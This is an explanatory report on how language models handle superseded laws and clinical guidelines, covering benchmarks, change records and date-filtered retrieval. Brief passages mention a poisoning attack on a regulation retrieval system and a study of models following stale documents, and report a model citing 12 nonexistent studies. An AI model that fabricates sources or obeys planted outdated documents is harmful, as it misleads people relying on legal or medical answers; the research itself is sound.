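A chatbot that searches official sources can still find a rule from the wrong year. Caroline Bruckner, a tax professor at American University, told CBS News in *Should you use AI to file your taxes?* that IRS.gov has to carry what was true in 2020 as well as what was true in 2025. People still need the older pages for tasks such as correcting an old return. A model asked a general question about deductions may draw on those pages and list deductions that no longer apply.

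Current pages can also mislead models. Julie Siegel, a former Treasury official, warned in the same article that a heading such as "No tax on overtime" might lead a model to conclude that overtime pay is untaxed. The IRS fact sheet uses that heading and lists the limits in the text below it. Some official documents also lagged behind the act. The IRS left the forms on which employers report wages and tips unchanged for 2025 and published separate guidance so that workers could calculate the deduction themselves.

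Unofficial legal writing also contains outdated rules. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) traced published answers to legal questions back to the version of the law they relied on. In 116 cases, the answer's date pointed to the 2019 Labor Code, but its wording came from the repealed 2012 code. Some of these answers may have been correct because they concerned events from before the change. Such text is poor training material for questions about dates, since an answer published in 2022 may apply the law of 2018, rightly or wrongly, without mentioning it. Legislatures add to the difficulty when they publish only the amendments, because models often get the text wrong when merging amendments into a statute, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) notes.

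### Recalling which version was in force

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what models remember about the dates of Chinese statutes. The benchmark, published in August 2026, has nine tasks, three of which test this memory without supplying any documents. In one, models must give the exact day a version of a statute took effect (485 questions). In another, they must identify which version of a law was in force on a given date (452 questions). For example, the correct answer for China's Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998 is the original version, because the 2009 amendment came later. In the third, they must answer yes or no to whether a particular version was in force on a given date (480 questions).

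The table gives the percentage of correct answers from all eight models. Where there are two figures, the first is for when the model answered directly and the second is for when it reasoned before answering.

| Model | Effective date | Version in force | In force on a date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.6 / 80.6 | 60.0 / 58.6 | 66.9 / 90.8 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87.8 / 85.8 | 59.5 / 60.6 | 64.2 / 92.9 |
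| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7 | 47.6 | 92.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.5 / 85.4 | 45.6 / 57.7 | 60.8 / 90.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45.0 / 59.0 | 40.0 / 37.4 | 49.2 / 78.9 |
| LegalOne-8B | 43.7 / 74.2 | 24.6 / 47.1 | 54.8 / 86.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.6 / 5.6 | 12.8 / 4.2 | 53.5 / 45.2 |
| DISC-LawLLM-7B | 24.7 / 13.6 | 10.6 / 14.2 | 50.2 / 45.0 |

Reasoning raised the stronger models' scores on the yes-or-no questions by 24 to 30 points but helped much less with naming the version. This is probably because the yes-or-no question supplies the version, so a model can work out the answer if it remembers roughly when that version took effect, whereas naming the version requires recalling the law's whole series of amendments. DISC-LawLLM-7B, a model built for Chinese law and trained on legal text, did no better than chance on the yes-or-no questions.

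The best score for naming the version was 60.6%. On average, 85% of the errors gave the right law with a wrong or missing version label. The instructions were to give the law's name alone if the original version applied, so an answer without a label counted as "the original". Missing labels made up about 60% of GPT-5.4's label errors when it answered directly. The model may have treated the original text as still in force, or it may just have named the law as people usually do. LegalOne-8B more often made the opposite mistake and attached an amendment to a law that was still in its original version.

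LexKairos also does not test whether a model knows the content of the versions. A model could state the rule introduced by the 2009 amendment without being able to name the amendment, or it could name the amendment correctly but describe the older rule.

### Applying new law to old cases

A test built from court judgments comes closer to what a lawyer would ask. China's Civil Code replaced several earlier statutes in January 2021, but courts kept applying those statutes to many older events. For example, a 2023 ruling on a guarantee given in 2016 may have to use the earlier law. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half decided under the old statutes and half under the Code. They gave nine models the facts and the claimant's demands, without the court's reasoning, and asked which provisions applied. The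 score is the number of provisions that both the model and the court cited in the same version, divided by the total number that either cited.

In samples from the two halves, every model scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 0.03 on old-law cases regardless of how much reasoning it did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors were citations of the Civil Code where an earlier statute governed. At most 14% were citations of an earlier statute where the Civil Code governed.

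This is the opposite of what happened with the tips deduction, and the age of the change probably explains much of the difference. Writers had discussed the Civil Code for years before developers trained these models, while the tips deduction was new. The models do not seem to have lacked information about the old law. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues gave them 50 provisions and asked whether each came from the Code or from the earlier statute, they answered 88% to 100% correctly. The models also did well on 16 questions about when each law applies, but they still used the newer law by default.

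A short reminder to consider when events took place and whether the law is retroactive raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, reaching between 0.10 and 0.13. The researchers tested the reminder only on old-law cases, so they would not have seen whether it also made models apply repealed statutes to new facts.

The scores do not measure how many of these errors would change the outcome of a case. The Civil Code kept much of the earlier law, so a model could cite the wrong version and still reach the right result. Other rules changed in substance. For example, the Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, while the earlier Succession Law gave this right only to the descendants of a dead child.

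For French tax law, Cymbler and colleagues report that eleven models answered only 3.0% of 209 questions about past rules correctly from memory. They had already dropped every question that any of the models answered correctly in earlier trials, so this figure cannot serve as an error rate. They also write that a leading model asked for the 2018 corporate tax rate will "reliably" give today's 25%, but later say they avoided such well-known rates because leading models have memorised them. The two statements can hardly both be true, and the second fits their decision to build the test from obscure thresholds and allowances.

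### Financial, privacy and building rules

Few studies measure outdated answers in other fields of regulation. Several recent benchmarks test whether models apply rules correctly, but they fix or supply the version of the rules to use. *Law And Order* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, on US tax returns for 2025 and gives them the tax instructions. In *JFinBench* (2026), which uses Japanese financial exams, an AI agent looks up each statute as it stood on the exam's reference date. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) grades answers on European financial regulation for accuracy, completeness, topic and citations, so an outdated answer would lose marks like any other wrong answer. For building rules, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports a very small test in which a retrieval system presented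 a provision that had not yet taken effect as current in one of five questions.

The nearest result for privacy and finance comes from a test of whether models use the rule they are given. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) asked five open models whether cases complied with a supplied rule, across 20 areas that included data protection and finance. They then altered the rule and left the case unchanged. Deleting the rule changed 5.3% of the verdicts, and replacing it with one from another field changed 8.2%. For rules containing "must" or "shall", inserting "not" after that word changed 7.0%.

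This is partly because many of the cases were easy enough to judge without the rule. When deleting the rule made a correct verdict wrong, the models did respond closely to changes in the rule. But the four general-purpose models scored about 90% on the original cases while rarely reacting to the rule's content. A compliance team that swapped in a revised privacy rule and saw the same high accuracy on its old test cases would not know whether the model was following the revision.

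## Recording what changed, from when and on whose authority

When an issuer publishes a revised document, the operator first needs to list the rules that changed so that it knows which ones to update. Each entry, called a change record, gives the old rule, the new rule, the date the new rule takes effect and the authority behind it. Engineers later use the dates to filter searches by the period in which each rule is valid, and testers use the old and new wording to write probe questions.

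To produce these records, someone has to watch for new versions from the issuer, match each one to the version before it, extract each change, and note its effective date and what it replaces. An expert then has to approve each record, and someone has to find every prompt, document and test that depends on the old rule. Language models can help with most of this, but they make enough mistakes that an expert still has to check the records.

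### Watching the issuer

Official texts can lag behind the law. Germany publishes amendments in its Federal Law Gazette, while a separate website shows each statute with its amendments worked in, known as the consolidated text. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that a data protection act effective from 14 May 2024 was still missing from the consolidated text on 30 July 2025. Courts miss changes too. In October 2019, a court barred evening and Sunday afternoon matches at SC Freiburg's new football stadium, relying on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier with limits five decibels higher.

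An operator therefore has to watch both the publication that makes the change and the one that summarises it. For sacituzumab govitecan, that meant watching both the FDA and the EAU.

An operator might also use a model to predict changes before the issuer publishes them. May (2026), in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, tested this on a guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. The guideline comes from Onkopedia, the guideline portal of the German-speaking countries' cancer societies. In August 2025, two models with web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, proposed updates to the 2021 edition. Onkopedia published its revision that October, so the models could not have copied it. Two specialists identified 30 substantive changes in the revision and gave the models one point for each change they predicted and half a point for a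 partial prediction. The OpenAI model scored 40% and Gemini 36.7%.

The models identified prominent trials and new disease classifications but missed all four changes on radiotherapy. They also proposed changes that the panel did not make, such as treating drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard of care. The OpenAI model cited 12 studies that do not exist.

An operator could use these predictions as a list of topics to watch, but should not add them to a system as rules before the issuer adopts them. The test covered only one guideline, which its panel had largely rewritten after four years, so smaller updates may be easier to predict.

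### Extracting the changes

Once the new version is out, a model can compare it with the old one instead of guessing what changed. It needs a definition of what counts as a change, or it will fill the list with trivial edits such as corrected commas. Prior and colleagues, in their 2026 benchmark of German legal questions, counted a change as substantive if it altered rights or obligations, requirements, deadlines, thresholds, percentages, amounts or jurisdictions. For the lymphoma guideline, May's specialists counted new treatment options, diagnostic criteria, evidence grades and disease classifications, and ignored changes of style or structure.

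Having the model extract one change at a time is probably safer than asking for the whole list in one long answer. When May gave the OpenAI model the name of a single clinical trial and asked for ten facts about it, 99.2% of the answers across 80 trials were correct. In the model's long draft of the lymphoma update, only 16 of the 26 trial results were correct, with 11 of 13 right in the first half and 5 of 13 in the second. The gap is large, although the two tasks differ in more than length and the second set of numbers is small.

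Statutes are harder when the legislature publishes only its amendments. In a simplified example from Prior, Hof and colleagues, the law limits the liability of volunteer board members who earn up to 3,000 euros a year, and the amendment is an instruction to replace "3,000" with "5,000". The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, real amendments to four German codes and compared its output with the consolidated text. They also had it apply several amendments in sequence, 2.79 on average.

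| Code | Single amendments | Exact match (%) | Chains | Exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 177 | 59.3 | 9 | 55.6 |
| Criminal Code | 162 | 75.9 | 28 | 28.7 |
| Commercial Code | 254 | 52.8 | 37 | 27.0 |
| Income Tax Act | 315 | 30.2 | 43 | 2.4 |
| All | 908 | 50.3 | 117 | 20.5 |

The result for chains is roughly what accumulating errors would produce. If each amendment independently had a 50% chance of being applied correctly, about one in seven chains of average length would be exact, compared with the one in five observed. An operator can limit the accumulation by having someone check each new text before the model applies the next amendment.

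These errors barely lower automatic similarity scores. The Income Tax Act had the fewest exact matches of the four codes but the highest score for similarity in meaning, about 99%, because a long paragraph with one wrong threshold is still nearly identical to the correct one. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact texts and judged that 36 materially changed the section and another 12 made major changes or affected important rights. If those 100 are typical, roughly a quarter of single amendments would leave a material error in the statute. Of the 100 texts, 78 needed no more than a local edit of a few sentences to repair.

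The researchers attribute much of the poor result on the Income Tax Act to errors in extracting the amendments from multi-column gazette PDFs, rather than to the model. Earlier work they cite also suggests that the format of the source files matters. A 2008 Japanese system reached 99.47% accuracy with sixteen text-matching patterns and well-structured files, while a Greek system that worked from inconsistent PDFs reached 37.1%, or 59.4% after manual corrections. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2024) reports a success rate of more than 63% on a difficult French bill. An operator who can get structured files from the issuer may gain more from them than from a better model.

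Silber (2023) points out in *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* that consolidation must apply changes to the letter, without interpreting them. His approach turns each written instruction into a small computer program that edits the text. A model could write that program and ordinary software could make the replacement. The software could stop with an error if it didn't find "3,000" in the old text, whereas a model that rewrites the whole paragraph gives no such warning.

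### A filled-in change record

Prior and colleagues' 2026 benchmark includes a revision about German tenants who object to a landlord's notice of termination. The record below is for that revision. The entries for dependent material and approval are examples of what the operator of a tenant advice system might write.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Issuer and jurisdiction | Federal legislature, Germany |
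| Provision | Civil Code (BGB), section 574b, paragraph 1, sentence 1 |
| Old rule | The tenant must object in writing, with a handwritten signature |
| New rule | The tenant may object in text form, meaning a legible declaration on a durable medium that names the sender. An email is enough |
| Kind of change | Substantive: looser formal requirement |
| Effective date | 1 January 2025 |
| Last day of the old rule | 31 December 2024 |
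| Date that decides the version | The day the tenant declares the objection |
| Status | In force, with no later replacement on record |
| Source | Unofficial consolidated text on buzer.de. The reviewer still has to add the amending act and its publication date from the Federal Law Gazette |
| Test case | A tenant objects by email on 20 February 2025. Old answer: invalid. New answer: valid |
| Dependent material | System prompt on notice periods, template for objection letters, stored articles on section 574b |
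| Approval | Pending, with a tenancy lawyer |

The record keeps the old rule because testers need it to recognise outdated answers and because it still governs earlier cases. For example, an objection emailed in December 2024 was invalid, but a system that had learned only "email is enough" would treat it as valid.

The record has separate fields for the effective date and the date that decides which version applies because the two can differ. LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules that computers can process, has separate entries for in-force, efficacy and application times, as *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* notes. Roughly, these are when a rule is part of the law, when it has effect and when the events it governs take place. The US deduction for tips, which also covers months before it became law, would need more than one date.

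The same fields would be useful for clinical documents. For a new edition of a guideline, the operator could record when the society published it, when the hospital starts using it, and whether it applies to patients who began treatment under the old edition. If the guideline doesn't specify the last two, a clinician has to decide, and the record should name that clinician.

### What the expert has to check

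The expert should expect errors in any record drafted by a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* describes a record of 186 links between old and new clauses, which an AI system extracted from Indian regulations on rooftop solar power. Reviewers checked a random sample of 34. They confirmed 25, found that four described the wrong kind of change, and judged that five were not changes at all. The reviewers were not lawyers, and nobody measured how many real changes the system missed.

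The model's instructions can make such errors more likely. Prior, Hof and colleagues told GPT-4.1 that an effective date must never be missing, and to pick the most likely article if it was unsure which one amended the law. An experiment may need complete data, but in a live system these instructions can lead to guesses that look like facts. It is safer to let the model leave a field blank and send the record to a person.

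Changes missing from the record are harder to spot than changes recorded wrongly, and they can mislead other parts of the system. The main experiment in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* used internet technical standards, whose publisher keeps an exact list of which document replaced which. Four model judges decided whether an answer cited a document that was still in force. Given only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. The researchers then removed those replacements from the record, so that it listed the old documents as in force. When the judges saw the record's entries alongside the same titles, dates and abstracts, Gemini caught one of the 24, GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 17 to 9.

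Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded" did not solve the problem. Warning those three judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches they had lost, but it also brought back false alarms. An operator should therefore record when someone last checked each rule, even if the check found no change, and tell any model that uses the record which parts nobody has checked.

The new document can also contain mistakes. May had Gemini look for errors in 28 Onkopedia guidelines updated in 2025 and had the OpenAI model check what Gemini flagged. This turned up a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, and content errors in most of them. One guideline had an error in the formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to assess risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia, and the error could have made a high-risk patient look low-risk. Another still described a maintenance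 treatment as "off-label" after regulators had extended its approval. Running the two models cost less than $0.50 per guideline, and a person needed 10 to 15 minutes to verify the results.

This check takes little effort to run before approving a set of change records, although May did not measure how many errors the models missed. If the expert finds a mistake in the guideline, the record should show both the printed rule and the suspected correction until the issuer responds. Otherwise the operator's version will differ from the official one with no record of why.

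### Finding what depends on the old rule

After approval, someone has to find every place where the system still uses the old rule. In law, citations help locate these places. *Bundesrecht* (Darji, Heckelmann and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that recognises references to German federal law, including abbreviated ones, and links each to the provision it cites. An operator could run it over all prompts, stored documents and test questions to list those that mention section 574b.

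A citation search will miss text that states the rule without citing it, such as the instruction "sign the letter by hand" in a template for tenants. The operator also has to search for the old wording and for terms a writer would probably use, such as "signature" and "objection". For clinical rules, the drug name and the old dose are often better search terms than the guideline's title. Old test questions matter as much as old prompts, because a test still scored against the superseded answer will mark the corrected system as wrong.

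### When authorities disagree

Sometimes two authorities give different rules for the same case, as has happened with childhood vaccines in the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issues the federal schedule. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the professional body for children's doctors, approves its own schedule, as its *All About the AAP Recommended Immunization Schedule* (2026) explains.

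In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee and appointed new ones. The AAP and other medical groups sued over later changes to vaccine policy. In January 2026, the health department cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child, according to a physician's commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, *Executive Order on Vaccines Bypasses an Evidence‑Based Process*. A federal judge blocked the cut in March and suspended the new appointments.

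President Trump responded on 10 August with an executive order that endorses the shorter list and calls for separate measles, mumps and rubella shots, which are not available in the United States (AP, *Trump signs order calling for spacing out childhood vaccines*, 2026). According to the commentary, an executive order cannot by itself change the recommendations, and the AAP still recommends the full set.

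At the end of October 2026, the government's appeal was still pending and the committee had not met since December 2025, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, in the advocacy newsletter tdefender. Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one judge at the appeal hearing said he couldn't tell what authority the lower court's order rested on. A government win might not bring back the shorter schedule, because the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments, according to Siri's *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, a lawyer's commentary hostile to the AAP. Several states are also suing over the cuts, and Berg (2026), in *Feds Say States Lack Standing To Sue Over HHS Vax Overhaul*, reported on 26 October that the government had again asked a court to dismiss their case.

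A system that always used the newest federal document would get this wrong, because the January cut is blocked and the August order is not a CDC schedule. A change record therefore needs a status field, with entries such as "announced", "in force" and "blocked by a court", and someone has to update it when a court rules.

The operator also has to name the authority that the system follows. Otherwise, the answer will depend on which document the search finds or which schedule was more common in the training data, and two parents with the same question may get different advice. Testers also need to know whose rule an answer should match before they can call it outdated. A children's clinic might choose the AAP, while a federal programme might have to follow the CDC. In either case, a person responsible for the choice should make it, and the operator should keep monitoring the other authority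 to know where the two differ.

Users need to know about a disagreement when it affects their decision. For example, the AAP recommends the rotavirus vaccine routinely, while the August order leaves it to a joint decision with a doctor, according to the text therandomarchivist reposted in *New U.S. "Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations"*. A system that follows the AAP could give the AAP's advice with the date of its schedule, and add that the White House list differs and that a court has blocked the health department's cuts. It should not imply that the evidence is evenly balanced. AP reports that decades of studies have found no link between vaccines and autism, though Trump suggested one when he signed the order.

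If the parent asks which vaccines a child needs to attend school, the system can't answer from either schedule, because states set those requirements. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) adds that states are increasingly separating their policies from the federal recommendations. The system would need a separate change record for each state it covers.

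## Retrieving the right version of a guideline or law

Once an operator has approved change records, its retrieval system can use them to tell two versions of a rule apart. An ordinary search can't do this reliably because it ranks passages by how well they match the question. The old and new versions of the German rule on tenants' objections differ by only a few words, so a tenant's question would match both almost equally well. *VersionRAG* (2025) attributes the failure of standard systems to this way of ranking, which doesn't account for the version the question is about.

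A versioned store keeps every version of a rule and records when each one is valid. The system can then exclude the versions that don't apply before ranking the rest.

### From a document to a dated answer

The procedure has six steps:

1. Split each document by rule, so that every entry holds one recommendation or provision in one version.
2. Attach the issuer, the place where the rule applies and the validity interval, copied from the approved change record.
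3. Work out the governing date, which is the date that decides which version applies to the case.
4. Discard every version that was not in force on that date, along with rules from the wrong issuer or place.
5. Rank the remaining entries by how well they match the question.
6. Give the model the best matches and show the user which version the answer relies on.

The fourth step is a simple comparison. For a governing date *d*, the system keeps a version only if

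start date ≤ *d* < end date

The end date is the first day the version no longer applies, usually the start date of its replacement. If nothing has replaced the version, the field stays empty and the system treats the end date as in the future.

The two signs differ so that exactly one version passes on the day of a change. The old written-form rule for German tenants has an end date of 1 January 2025, so an objection on that day falls under the new rule. The change record gives 31 December 2024 as the old rule's last day. If an engineer copied that date into the end field, a search for 31 December would return neither version.

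For the fifth step, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, describe a system that covers 16 major Chinese statutes in all their historical versions. After filtering by date, it ranks the remaining articles in three ways: by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning, and by BM25, a standard formula that gives more weight to rare words. It then combines the three ranks:

score = 3/(60 + keyword rank) + 2/(60 + meaning rank) + 1/(60 + BM25 rank)

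An article that comes first, third and second scores 3/61 + 2/63 + 1/62, or about 0.097. One that comes tenth in all three rankings scores about 0.086. The score doesn't use dates, because the filter has already removed the versions that don't apply.

*VersionRAG* separates questions about what a version says from questions about which versions exist and what changed between them. A doctor who asks what changed in the 2025 bladder cancer guideline needs both that edition and the previous one, and a filter set to today's date would remove one of them. The system could answer such questions from the change records instead.

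The removal of a recommendation needs its own entry. Once the filter discards the EAU's 2024 advice on sacituzumab govitecan, the model may have only the old advice in its weights. The new entry would state that the EAU no longer recommends the drug for this cancer, and would have a start date and a source like any other rule.

### A worked example: the US cap on state and local taxes

US taxpayers who itemize their deductions can subtract state and local taxes from their federal taxable income, up to a cap. A 2017 tax act introduced the cap, and the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 4 July 2025 raised it, according to The Tax Adviser's *Cap raised, strings attached*. An IRS training page confirms that the cap rose from $10,000 to $40,000 for 2025 and that the increase ends before 2030. According to TaxSlayer Pro's *2025 One Big Beautiful Bill Act New Deduction Limit*, the cap rises by 1% a year,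 to $40,400 for 2026, and returns to $10,000 in 2030. Married people who file separately get half of each amount.

Suppose someone who paid $18,000 in state and local taxes in 2024 asks in March 2026 how much of it they can deduct on a late return for that year. The tax year, not the date of the question or the filing, determines which deduction cap applies, so the system can use 31 December 2024 as the governing date.

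| Version | Start date | End date | Cap | In force on 31 December 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 act | 1 January 2018 | 1 January 2025 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 2025 act, first year | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2026 | $40,000 | No |
| 2025 act, second year | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | $40,400 | No |

Only the first version passes. The system should answer that the taxpayer can deduct $10,000, cite the cap for tax years 2018 through 2024, and perhaps add that a higher cap applies from 2025. If it had used the date of the question, it would have applied the $40,400 cap and let the taxpayer deduct all $18,000. At a 24% tax rate, the extra $8,000 deduction would make them underpay by $1,920.

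The dates in the table need some care. The new cap, like the tips deduction, also covers the months of 2025 before the act became law, so a store that used the enactment date would return the old cap for a question about taxes paid in March 2025.

The old cap's end date also changed. The 2017 act set the $10,000 limit through the end of 2025, but the 2025 act replaced it retroactively, as Pickett (2026) explains in *What OBBB Means for Your Clients' Itemized Deductions*. A store built in May 2025 would have given the old version an end date of 1 January 2026. If someone later added the $40,000 version without correcting that date, both caps would pass the filter for 2025.

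Correcting the date would erase the store's record of what the law was in May 2025. An adviser who said that month that the 2025 cap was $10,000 was right at the time. To check old advice fairly, an operator also needs to record when each version became law and keep the earlier end date in the change history.

Splitting a page in the wrong place can undo all of this, as it could with the FDA's announcement on sacituzumab govitecan. USAFacts' *State and Local Tax (SALT) deduction definition* states that the deduction is "currently capped at $10,000 per year" before explaining that the cap rises for 2025. The page also says that the $40,000 limit applies to people with incomes of $500,000 or less, so the entry containing the cap should include that condition.

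### Testing the date filter on German statutes

The most direct test of this approach is the benchmark of German statutory questions by Prior and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro Preview generated 697 questions and answers from successive versions of six statutes. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer accepted 312 of them. The questions fall into three groups:

- 115 questions depend on an amendment that took effect after the models' training cutoff, like the one about the tenant's email.
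- 113 questions depend on an older version of one provision. In one of them, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful then, but it would have been lawful from 24 August 2017.
- 84 questions require several provisions, at least one of them in an older version. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The company can recover only €1 million, because the cap of €1.5 million came later.

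ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered the first group of questions, and ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 answered the other two. Each model answered from memory, with web search, and with each of two designs that filtered a store of statutes by date. Both designs used a text-matching pattern to find the date in the question and had the model name the relevant statute. One then searched the paragraphs valid on that date by similarity of meaning. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose which paragraphs to read.

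Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the answers. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of answers with full marks for the legal outcome, followed by the percentage with full marks for applying the right version.

| Questions | Model | Memory only | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | ChatGPT-5.1 | 40 / 14 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 75 | 83 / 73 |
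| After the cutoff | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24 / 5 | 63 / 56 | 87 / 70 | 83 / 71 |
| Older law, one provision | ChatGPT-5.2 | 50 / 35 | 47 / 45 | 73 / 56 | 73 / 48 |
| Older law, one provision | Claude Opus 4.5 | 35 / 15 | 64 / 63 | 79 / 73 | 81 / 68 |
| Older law, one provision | DeepSeek v3.2 | 37 / 12 | 40 / 15 | 50 / 48 | 44 / 47 |
| Older law, several provisions | ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 57 / 40 | 62 / 50 |
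| Older law, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 74 / 52 | 79 / 67 |
| Older law, several provisions | DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 39 / 30 | 45 / 32 |

The two date-filtered designs gave the best results for every model and question type. They did about equally well, and the differences between them were not statistically significant on the questions after the cutoff.

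Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so guessing would get about half of those right. From memory, ChatGPT-5.1 did worse than that on amendments after its cutoff. It may have been confidently applying the old law, since the questions were designed so that the old version leads to a different result. None of its answers from memory got full marks for legal reasoning, compared with 46% to 50% when it had the filtered statutes.

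The memory-only scores probably somewhat understate the models' ability. The prompt required them to rely solely on the legal texts provided and to refuse if the information was insufficient, but this setting provided no texts. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 25 of the 113 questions on a single older provision. It got about 35% of the outcomes right across all 113 questions and about 45% across the 88 it answered, which is still far below its results with the filter.

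By contrast, ChatGPT-5.2 refused more often when it had retrieved text. With the similarity search, it declined 20 of the 84 questions on several provisions, perhaps because the search had missed a paragraph it needed. It got three quarters of the remaining outcomes right. For a lawyer, a refusal in such cases is better than an answer based on the wrong paragraph.

Web search was much less consistent. It helped Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's scores for outcomes under older law. With web search, answers about events since late October 2014 scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers about earlier events. The other settings showed no significant difference. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current statute for an old case. DeepSeek's web results aren't directly comparable, because a script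 ran its searches and gave it short excerpts, while the other models chose their own searches.

The comparison does not isolate the date filter's effect, because the filtered systems also had a clean collection of statutes, which web search lacked. Prior and colleagues report that accuracy dropped substantially when they removed the filter for a subset of questions, but they don't say by how much. A full comparison of the same collection with and without the filter would be more informative.

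The filter also left many errors. The models got full marks for the version in only 30% to 75% of filtered answers, even though the filter should have kept versions from the wrong period out of their context. The search may have missed the provision, the pattern may have picked the wrong date, or the model may have answered from memory. The paper doesn't separate these causes. Reasoning was weakest on questions about several provisions, where it got full marks in 7% to 37% of filtered answers.

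The model that graded the answers comes from the same family as the one that wrote the questions. However, a legal expert independently scored 192 of the answers and mostly agreed with the grading model, with a kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They agreed most on outcomes and least on whether an answer cited the right provisions.

### Supplying a clinical guideline

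Clinical studies have mostly tested an easier task, in which the system has only one version of a guideline to draw on. Siepmann, Schneider and colleagues (2025) ran an early test with GPT-4 in *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations*. They questioned it five and six days after the World Health Organization (WHO) published a new hepatitis B guideline on 29 March 2024, so the model could hardly have learned the new text.

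The test used five cases written around differences between the 2015 and 2024 guidelines. In one case, a 36-year-old man has raised liver enzymes and 3,000 international units of viral DNA per millilitre of blood. The 2024 guideline lowered the treatment threshold from 20,000 units to 2,000, so he now qualifies. GPT-4 answered each case first from memory and then with the whole guideline attached as a PDF.

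Seven physicians judged whether each answer agreed with the 2024 guideline. Agreement rose from 51% to 91% (18 and 32 of the 35 judgements). The physicians' average ratings for clarity and for use of the patient's details also rose.

This early result comes from a very small test of a model that is now old. The second answer always came in the same chat as the first, so the first could have influenced it. The physicians agreed only moderately on whether answers followed the guideline. The study still shows that supplying a new guideline can correct a model's answers within days of publication. But GPT-4 received only the correct edition, so the study didn't test whether the model would have chosen correctly between the 2015 and 2024 texts.

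In a larger study, *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (August 2026), Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues compared newer models with and without access to the German guideline on diagnosing and treating cancer of the oral cavity. For retrieval, they cut the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens and gave each model the five best matches for each of 50 questions. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers without being told which had used retrieval.

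Retrieval raised accuracy by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point scale. Mistral Small 3.2 gained the most, rising from 3.40 to 4.34. GPT-5 rose from 4.18 to 4.48, but the gain was not statistically significant. Strong models had less room to improve, which may partly explain the pattern. The share of answers with invented or contradictory claims fell more evenly across models, from 42% to 4% on average and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5.

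Vollmer and colleagues originally planned to rely on surgeons' ratings. They removed citations from the answers to hide which had used the guideline, but the surgeons still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. The researchers therefore put more weight on the search logs, which show that the search found the right part of the guideline for 92% of questions. DeepSeek's accuracy was 4.44 when it relied on the search and 4.96 when they gave it the correct section directly, so a better search would probably remove some of the remaining errors.

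The guideline dates from March 2021, so the models had several years of later text to learn it from. Retrieval still helped, which suggests it is worth using even for rules that haven't changed recently. But the store held only one version of the guideline, so the study doesn't test whether a system can handle a revision. The grader marked answers against the 2021 text, so a model could have lost points for using newer evidence.

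Citations matter for the last step of the procedure. With retrieval, between 51% and 89% of citations matched the retrieved passages, depending on the model. An operator can avoid mistakes in the version label by having ordinary software print it from the store's records instead of having the model write it.

### When an outdated document reaches the model

The clinical studies show that models benefit from a correct document. Models also tend to follow an outdated one, even when they have learned the current rule. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) measured this with 317 reversed rules and recommendations from medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One legal example is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to federal agencies until the US Supreme Court ended it in 2024.

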